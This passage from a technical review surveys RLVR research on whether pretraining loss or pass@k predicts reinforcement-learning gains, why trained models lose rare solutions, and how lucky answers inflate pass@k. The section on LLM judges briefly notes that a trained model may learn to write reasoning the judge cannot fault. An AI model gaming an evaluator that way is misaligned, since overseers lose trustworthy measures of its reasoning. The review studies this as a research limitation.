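The curve fit even better after RLVR. On the third and fourth difficulty levels, it explained 70% of the variation in pass@1 before RLVR and 98% at a reference level of 10^20 operations of RLVR compute. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.99. This fits the same explanation, because RLVR made the models more likely to choose the best continuation they had listed.

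Shen and colleagues combine their results in one formula,

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − 20),

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C the RLVR compute. The first term is the score at the reference level, and the second is the gain from each tenfold increase in RLVR compute. With their fitted constants, f is about 14% at a loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50. The gain g depends mostly on the amount of pretraining data. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains nearly 2 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RLVR compute.

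To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the run's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they first predicted the loss from N and D. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points. This last test is the closest to predicting a larger model's score before training it, and 4.8 points is a large error for scores in this range.

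The figure of 98% also relies on extrapolation. By the paper's compute formula, even the longest RLVR runs of the 20-million-parameter model used less than 10^19 operations, so its score at 10^20 comes from extending a straight line. The line can't continue indefinitely, and the smallest models' scores did start to level off. Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings for ten of these runs, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

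### Why pass@16 stayed flat

RLVR raised pass@1 throughout the sweep, but its effect on pass@16 depended on model size. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and in some runs it fell slightly. More pretraining often raised the larger models' pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RLVR.

The best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RLVR therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make. For pass@1, the fitted formula gives a best RLVR share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million. For pass@16, a larger share should go to pretraining.

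Shen and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the probability that a 50-million-parameter model assigned to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

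These changes can raise pass@1 without raising pass@16. Suppose a model solves each of two hard puzzles with probability 0.05, so pass@1 is 0.05 and pass@16 is 0.56. If RLVR raises the first probability to 0.30 and lowers the second to 0.005, average pass@1 triples to 0.15, but average pass@16 falls to 0.54.

### A check with a mathematics model

Chess differs from ordinary reasoning in its tiny vocabulary and exact checking, so Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical and other text and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RLVR on problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection.

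Similarly, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher pass@1 after RLVR, and the relationship tightened as RLVR compute grew. Checkpoints with more pretraining also improved faster. The experiment reports only pass@1, so it doesn't test whether loss predicts pass@k at larger k in mathematics.

The 14 checkpoints are also weaker evidence than the chess sweep that loss predicts the final score, because they all come from one training run, in which loss falls as tokens and compute rise. Loss, tokens and compute would therefore predict the score about equally well, as would any skill that improves steadily during pretraining. In the chess sweep, models of different sizes were trained on different amounts of data, and a single curve in loss still fit them all.

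### RLVR on early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested pass@k as the predictor. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RLVR directly to its checkpoints without fine-tuning them first. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, the results matched those of the usual sequence, which fine-tunes the model on one solution per problem before applying RLVR.

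On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints with higher pass@k before RLVR generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers could use pass@k as a quick check of whether RLVR will work. They plot the relationship but don't report fit statistics like those in the chess study or compare pass@k with loss. Most of the checkpoints come from the same few training runs, so the objection to the mathematics check applies here too.

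Some RLVR runs that started from checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The GSM8K scores above leave those runs out, so they make the results at the earliest checkpoints look more dependable than they were. A developer who could do only one run at this stage couldn't rely on base pass@k to rule out such a failure.

A high base score also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored higher on MATH than the 1-billion-parameter model, both before and after RLVR, but it did not gain more. Training the smaller model on 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased its gain from RLVR. Base pass@k may therefore predict a model's final score well but its gain from RLVR poorly.

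Direct RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RLVR after fine-tuning slightly lowered pass@32. This difference matters for the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones.

### Measuring pass@k after fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a model between pretraining and RLVR, they can measure it again before RLVR begins. They commonly start RLVR from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best accuracy. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and scoring them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

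In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@1 after fine-tuning predicted pass@1 after RLVR poorly, explaining only 43% of the variation. Eight passes over the same fine-tuning data gave higher accuracy than two before RLVR but worse results after it, despite using four times the compute. Training on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly during fine-tuning but led to smaller gains during RLVR.

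Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k and the loss on worked solutions kept out of fine-tuning were both better predictors than accuracy after fine-tuning. These measures raised R² and the rank correlation by up to 0.5, roughly doubling them in the best cases. The researchers used as many as 256 attempts per problem, which takes far less compute than an RLVR run that turns out badly.

The way models learn in RLVR helps explain why pass@k works better than pass@1. All the RLVR experiments described so far use GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

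Suppose one model has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.1, but their pass@8 scores are 0.57 and 0.10. In groups of eight attempts, the first model gets a mixture of right and wrong answers on 57% of problems, while the second never does.

The result for held-out loss seems to conflict with experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, in which repeating the fine-tuning data raised pass@k while held-out loss rose. However, Kang and colleagues also found that some repetition helps. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the examples did better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RLVR. They use held-out loss together with accuracy, and discard a checkpoint only if another is better on both.

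### Lower loss with worse reasoning

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases where a lower loss did not help. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model to solve puzzles in which clues determine which floor of a building each person lives on. After ordinary pretraining, they added a midtraining stage on worked solutions to such puzzles, then trained the model with RLVR on puzzles that combined the clues in new ways.

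The table shows six versions of midtraining, all starting from the same pretrained model. The loss is on general text, measured before RLVR.

| Passes over solutions | Learning rate | Loss on general text | pass@16 before RLVR | pass@1 after RLVR | pass@16 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 4.1 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 54.5% |
| 2 | Low | 5.3 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 55.3% |
| 4 | Low | 7.1 | 11.9% | 18.8% | 65.6% |
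| 1 | High | 12.2 | 8.3% | 21.8% | 72.4% |
| 2 | High | 12.4 | 12.8% | 24.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | High | 15.1 | 12.8% | 15.2% | 57.5% |

The version with the lowest loss and the highest pass@16 before RLVR had the worst results afterwards. The version that learned the puzzles best started RLVR with a loss of 12.4, which is higher than the 10.8 that a model would get by guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. It had practically lost the ability to predict ordinary text. The experiment covered only six versions of one small model, but it shows that neither loss nor pass@16 reliably predicts the results of RLVR when the training recipe changes.

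Song and colleagues also mixed five different amounts of the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining. The loss on general text was almost identical across the five models, between 2.537 and 2.540, but pass@16 before RLVR ranged from 1.8% to 13.1%. The models that had seen more solutions generally did better after RLVR as well. In this comparison, pass@k provided useful information that the loss did not.

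In a further test, the researchers added some of the original pretraining text to the RLVR stage. This lowered the loss on general text in all eight configurations, typically from about 2.6 to 2.54, but reasoning scores fell in most comparisons. The test shows that a developer can lower the loss on general text during RLVR without improving reasoning. It doesn't show that a base model with lower loss responds worse to RLVR, because the extra text was added after pretraining and took up part of each training update.

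### When the predictions hold

The chess study differs from these counterexamples mainly in how much it held fixed. All its models learned from the same kind of data and went through the same later stages, and the loss measured how well they predicted chess moves, which is close to the skill tested. The midtraining experiment changed the training recipe and measured the loss on text unrelated to the puzzles. The chess result agrees with the earlier finding that models trained on the same data tend to fall on one curve.

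Model families can also respond differently to the same training. Kang and colleagues gave a Mistral model and a Qwen model the same fine-tuning and RLVR. With more fine-tuning examples, the Mistral model scored higher both before and after RLVR. The Qwen model scored substantially higher before RLVR, but its score after RLVR stayed the same. A curve fitted to one of these families would forecast the other poorly, even if it fitted the first perfectly.

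The chess models covered a wide range of losses, so the formula could be off by a percentage point and still rank most of them correctly. Near a loss of 0.50, one percentage point of pass@1 corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.004. If two candidates' losses differ by less than that, the formula can't reliably predict which will do better after RLVR, even if they share the same data and recipe.

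Pass@k tests the skill directly, but the result depends on which problems the evaluator chooses. Song and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment with larger puzzles. Before RLVR, the midtrained model that later did best had a pass@16 of 0.4% on puzzles with 10 or 11 people. After RLVR, it reached 65%. The RLVR problems included smaller puzzles that the model could already solve, and it could learn from those first. Developers should therefore measure pass@k on the training problems, including the easy ones, to judge whether RLVR can get started.

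Even on the training problems, a pass@k near zero can have several causes. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes models that lack the individual skills a problem requires from models that have the skills but can't combine them. In experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints reliably carried out every individual step but did not improve under RLVR, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of training on complete solutions made RLVR effective. A model that lacks the individual skills would need to learn those first, through more pretraining, midtraining or fine-tuning.

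## Comparisons of base models with their reinforcement-trained versions

RLVR learns only from attempts that succeed during training, so it may do little more than turn a base model's occasional successes into frequent ones. Researchers can test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't and keep its lead as k grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models usually overtook them at large k.

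### Where the curves cross

The main mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had already applied GRPO directly to these base models, using problems from GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues sampled the base and trained versions in the same way, at a temperature of 0.6 and with no worked examples in the prompt. They sampled 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH (MATH500) and on a benchmark released with Minerva. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. For a set of olympiad problems, they sampled 128 attempts per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from the weaker Llama model.

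The base models generally caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead by k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two other trained models known for strong AIME results, started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models eventually overtook them too. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar, although the trained models were compared with instruction-tuned or distilled models instead of pure base models, because RLVR on them is less stable in those areas.

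A more controlled experiment gave less one-sided results. Yue and colleagues trained six versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. On 821 other Omni-MATH problems, three of the six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. On MATH500, all six were ahead, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. If the base model overtakes these models, it does so beyond 256 attempts.

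Training for longer made the losses clearer. The table shows the results for GRPO.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the drop in pass@256 on the test set is about seven problems. That could easily be noise, especially since the estimate uses exactly 256 attempts per problem. After 450 steps, the drop is about 43 problems, which is much harder to explain by chance. By then the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and its pass@1 was rising much faster on those problems than on new ones. Part of the decline may therefore come from repeating a small training set, as it does in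 fine-tuning.

### Evidence that the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Part of their evidence is that trained models solved few problems that their starting models never solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model found the right answer to 23 at least once, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. Its trained version did so for 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

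Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is low when the base model assigns high probability to a response's tokens on average. They took 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's responses. They interpret this as a sign that the base model would be likely to produce the trained model's responses.

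This is weak evidence because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, so a low value can hide one very unlikely token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, expressed in a single token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Compared with a token the model is certain of, this token raises the perplexity of the whole response by only about 1%, so the response could have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never write it.

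*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and its pass@1 on them was 23.5%. These problems were easy for a model specialised in mathematics, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

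In distillation, unlike in reinforcement training, the student model learns from a stronger model's solutions instead of its own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen mathematics model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Training can therefore raise the whole pass@k curve, and the test can detect this improvement.

### How a crossing arises

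Two changes are enough to make the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version cross. Training raises the success rate on problems that the base model already solves fairly often, and lowers it to almost zero on a few that the base model solves rarely. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The base model solves 60 of them with probability 0.3 each and another 10 with probability 0.02 each, and never solves the other 30. Training raises the 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers the 0.02 to 0.0001.

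| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | pass@100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.182 | 0.601 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Trained model | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 0.700 |

At one attempt, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model, but the curves cross at ten attempts. By then both models solve nearly all of the 60 easier problems, so which model is ahead depends on the 10 harder ones. The gap closes again at 100,000 attempts, because training made the model much less likely to solve those 10 problems on any given attempt, but still able to solve them.

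Yue and colleagues measured a similar change in success rates. On the Minerva benchmark, training increased the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved almost every time and reduced the number it solved occasionally. It also increased the number it never solved.

The trained model's responses are less varied than the base model's, but sampling at a higher temperature doesn't fully restore the successes lost in training. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. A higher temperature adds randomness to every token, whereas solving a problem the trained model now misses may require one particular step that training has made very unlikely.

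### Why training loses rare solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses come from sampling too few attempts during training. If the exact success rates were known, training could raise the rate on every problem where the rate was above zero. But GRPO typically samples only about eight attempts per problem at each update, and a problem provides no learning signal when all of them fail.

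| Success rate p | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% |

Updates that make the model more confident on easy problems can also make it more confident in a wrong approach to a hard one, because all problems share the model's parameters. This can happen even though failed groups don't directly reward wrong answers. If it happens before the model samples the rare correct solution often enough to reinforce it, the solution becomes too unlikely to find.

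Zhou predicts that the losses occur mainly on "boundary" problems, those with a success rate between about 0.002 and 0.10. To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH and compared it with the base model on 3,000 problems. Pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points over three runs.

The proposed remedy, per-problem base anchoring, starts by sampling eight attempts at each training problem from the original base model. If at least one succeeds, the model is trained on that problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities on that problem. With this method, pass@256 on the boundary problems rose by about 2 points. The next table compares it with simpler alternatives on all the problems, using one run of each.

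| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Leaving out the problems that anchoring would protect | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Per-problem base anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Anchoring did best on both measures, but some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. It reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 problems of all kinds. These counts can't describe the same set of problems. One of the paper's GRPO runs trained for 1,000 steps, yet its pass@1 and pass@256 on two benchmarks exactly match those of the 150-step run by Yue and colleagues. The proposed mechanism is plausible because it follows from how GRPO works, but the size of the effect and the benefit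 of anchoring need independent confirmation.

### Making long solutions reliable

RLVR is most likely to add an ability on problems with many steps, where improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a task consists of ten sums, and all ten must be right. A base model that gets each sum right 35% of the time completes the task with probability 0.35^10, or about 0.00003. If training raises its accuracy on each sum to 99.98%, it completes the task 99.8% of the time. The base model would need about 225,000 attempts to have the same chance of at least one correct answer.

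In a test with 1,024 attempts, the base model would fail this task about 97% of the time. A solution that takes 225,000 attempts to find is not a usable ability, even if it already existed in the model's output distribution. With twenty sums, the base model would need about 7 billion attempts.

The base model has a useful ability to do single sums. If the user could check each sum and have the model retry only the wrong ones, it would finish the ten-sum task after about 29 tries on average. Whether RLVR has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable therefore depends partly on whether the question is about the steps or the whole task.

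*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Zhilin Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this mechanism on artificial algebra problems, including a simplified Enigma machine and a Rubik's Cube. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts. On those they solved, their average success rate was about 60%. The models tended to be more accurate on problems whose individual steps they performed more accurately.

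This is good evidence that RLVR can make a model reliable on problems it almost never solved before, without training on any problem of that length. It doesn't show that the base model could never have solved them, because a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 2%. For example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. It would probably fail all 128 attempts but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000.

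Training improved the Llama and Gemma models most on operations they had been poor at, but made them less accurate on some they had been good at. The Qwen models lost much less accuracy. The same training run can therefore help a model solve long problems reliably while making it less accurate on other problems.

### Longer training

Higher accuracy on each step can also help RLVR learn from harder problems. At 35% accuracy per sum, only about one in 4,500 groups of eight attempts at the ten-sum task contains a success, so training on that task would be nearly useless. If training on easier problems first raises accuracy to 80% per sum, about 60% of the groups contain a success, and the ten-sum task becomes useful for training. A long run with problems of varied difficulty could repeat this process, with each improvement making harder problems learnable.

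Prolonged training could plausibly raise pass@k at large k in this way. This may also explain the large gains on bigger puzzles in the experiment by Song and colleagues. In mathematics, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that short training mostly improved answer format, while sustained training also modestly improved reasoning.

The decline in pass@256 over 450 steps shows that more training doesn't automatically produce this benefit. It doesn't rule the benefit out, because that run used the same 2,000 problems throughout. Yue and colleagues also trained with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight. This raised pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether larger-scale training would prevent this.

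### What follows from a crossing

If the pass@k curves cross and the base model's lead beyond that point is too large to be noise, training must have lowered the success rate on at least one problem. Otherwise, the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's at every k. Someone with a reliable verifier and enough attempts to get past the crossing would do better on that benchmark with the base model, at least at the sampling settings tested.

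A trained model may still have learned to solve new problems even if the base model overtakes it at large k. If training lets the model solve five new problems but leaves it unable to solve ten that it could solve before, its average pass@k at large k falls despite the five gains. Only a problem-by-problem comparison can reveal such gains, and the programming results include one.

The crossing also doesn't prove that the base model is better at reasoning in general. The base model may be ahead only because its responses are more varied, and the trained model is usually far more reliable on a single attempt. The crossing depends on the benchmark too. The base model could solve many of the problems in these tests within a few hundred attempts. On tasks like the ten sums, the trained model would stay ahead at any practical number of attempts.

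If a trained model's pass@k stays above the base model's up to k = 256, the trained model may have learned to solve new problems, or the base model may need more attempts to catch up.

### Training on pass@k

Since ordinary RLVR rewards single attempts, an obvious response to these losses is to reward success within k attempts instead. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. For a single problem with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k equals the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by

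k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

With k = 8, this multiplier is about 7.5 when p is 0.01, 3.8 when p is 0.1, and 0.06 when p is 0.5. Training on pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on each problem, but puts more weight on hard problems.

Yu points out that a larger weight doesn't help when every sampled attempt fails, though this is equally true of ordinary RLVR. Once a problem becomes easy, the weight approaches zero, so training does little to make the model more reliable on it. This hurts users who get only one attempt. Yu's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how large either effect is in practice.

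The argument also treats each problem separately, but a model learns from many at once. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the different weights pass@k gives to problems can reverse the overall direction of training. Suppose a benchmark has nine easy problems with p = 0.8 and one hard problem with p = 0.05. With k = 8, the hard problem gets more than 50,000 times the weight of each easy one. If an update raises the hard problem's success rate to 0.10 but lowers the others to 0.78, pass@8 rises by about 2.3 points while pass@1 falls by 1.3 points.

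Barakat and colleagues observed this trade-off in five runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8. After 500 steps, pass@8 on MATH500 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, but pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. As their theory predicts, the gradients of the two scores increasingly conflicted during training.

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhipeng Chen, Qin and colleagues rewarded sets of attempts. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, and each possible set of k attempts earns a reward if it contains a correct answer. The average reward over all the sets equals the standard estimate of pass@k, so the researchers could calculate each attempt's effect on training without listing the sets. The table gives pass@1 and pass@k on a collection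 of logic and arithmetic puzzles.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@k | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| On pass@1 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| On pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| On pass@k, then on pass@1 | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

For the smaller Qwen model, training on pass@k gave higher pass@1 and pass@k than ordinary training. For the larger one, it gave a slightly higher pass@k but a slightly lower pass@1. A third model, trained on questions with images, showed the same pattern as the larger Qwen model. All three had their best pass@1 after a second stage of ordinary training, although that stage also gave them more training in total.

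The smaller model's results on cryptography puzzles suggest why it gained so much. After ordinary training, its pass@1 on these puzzles was 1.2%, while the larger model reached 95.8% with the same method. After training on pass@k, the smaller model scored 14.0%, and the second stage raised this to 96.9%. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to exploration. Ordinary training had narrowed the model to a few safe approaches, while training on pass@k kept its wrong answers more varied.

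The difference in starting scores may explain why pass@1 rose here but fell in the runs by Barakat and colleagues. A model that solves 5% of problems on the first attempt has few easy successes to lose, so almost any progress on hard problems raises its average. A model that starts at 70% has many more to lose, and training on pass@8 gives it almost no reward for solving easy problems consistently.

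## Audits of correct answers: guessing, flawed reasoning and reliability

Most of the mathematics experiments check only final answers, so a model that solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts gets nearly full credit at large k, whether it reasoned validly or guessed. This matters for the dispute over RLVR because the base models' lead at large k depends on these rare successes.

### The guessing floor

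If a question has m possible answers, a program that picks one at random is right with probability 1/m, so its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The middle row corresponds to a real test in *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the one on unit tests with the same short title. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values.

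Language models don't guess uniformly, so their scores can be higher or lower than these. A model that correctly narrows an AIME answer to 50 candidates and then guesses among them has a pass@128 of 0.92, but one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer can score far below random guessing. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond have four options each, so random guessing gives a pass@32 of 0.9999. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 50.5% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

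Some researchers now restrict pass@k to limit the effect of guessing. Le and colleagues report it only up to k = 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. This limit works for AIME, where 32 random guesses succeed only 3% of the time, but not for GPQA-Diamond, which they still included. Their training method, which encourages varied responses, gave Qwen3-1.7B a pass@32 of 76.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 66.9% for ordinary GRPO. More varied guesses could explain part of that gain.

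*INFUSER* (Siyu Chen, Lu et al., 2026) leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k curves. On four mathematics benchmarks, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 128. On BBEH, a general reasoning benchmark with a wide range of possible answers, the two models' curves crossed at k = 4. Random guessing has little effect on BBEH, so it can't be the only cause of crossings.

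Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, provided the tests are thorough. A program that prints "yes" or "no" at random passes ten yes-or-no tests about once in 1,024 attempts, roughly as often as a random guess succeeds on AIME. If each test instead requires a number between 0 and 999, the chance falls to one in 10^30. In formal mathematics, the proof checker examines every step, so a proof that a model finds by luck is still valid.

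### Checking the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. CoT-Pass@K uses the same estimator as pass@k.

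In one of their examples, two mistakes produce a right answer. An AIME 2024 problem asks for the largest number that BD² always exceeds, where BD is a diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. It then got a corner's coordinates wrong, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

Checking every response by hand would take too long, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. They instructed it to go through each solution step by step, list any calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts or missing steps, and decide whether the reasoning was sound. The judge checked each response three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, from a majority,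 or from all three.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under plain pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained one as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the cutoff date for the base model's training data.

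The stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, made less difference elsewhere. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model could produce sound solutions to most problems with enough attempts, so the trained model had little advantage at large k. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suggest this is because all the training problems had whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics questions and free-form answers. They also tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. At large k, RLVR gave it no clear lead on either AIME paper, even by CoT-Pass@K. Lucky answers therefore seem to explain some of the crossings but not all.

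### Can the judge be trusted?

CoT-Pass@K can still reward flawed reasoning if the judge makes mistakes, because the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 1% of attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those. Over 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 40%. Requiring approval from three independent checks would reduce this to about 0.1%. But the same judge reads the same response each time, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes, and the real improvement could be much smaller.

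The judge could also reject sound reasoning. It is instructed to count missing steps as errors, so it might fail a short but valid solution. If the base model tends to write shorter solutions than the trained one, this would widen the measured gap between them for reasons unrelated to the quality of their reasoning.

Wen and colleagues inspected some of the judge's decisions themselves, concentrating on problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly but for which its CoT-Pass@K was zero. They agreed that the judge had found critical errors. This is evidence that the judge was right to reject those responses, but it doesn't show how often the judge wrongly approved responses from the trained model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors. A better test would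 have mathematicians grade samples from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

Earlier human checks by Brown and colleagues on GSM8K and by Lewkowycz and colleagues on MATH suggest that many correct answers counted by plain pass@k have sound reasoning. These problems are easier than most AIME problems, where a larger share of the base model's rare successes could be luck.

The programming results in the same paper don't depend on a judge. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it was trained from with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. The trained model had clearly higher pass@k on most versions. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead on the newest version, and its advantage at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems. These results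 are stronger evidence than the AIME results that RLVR can raise pass@k at large k. The outcome may depend on the training recipe, though, since Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake trained ones in programming as k grew.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO should make sound reasoning more common even when the reward depends only on the final answer, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem contain sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.64 above this and the others 0.16 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

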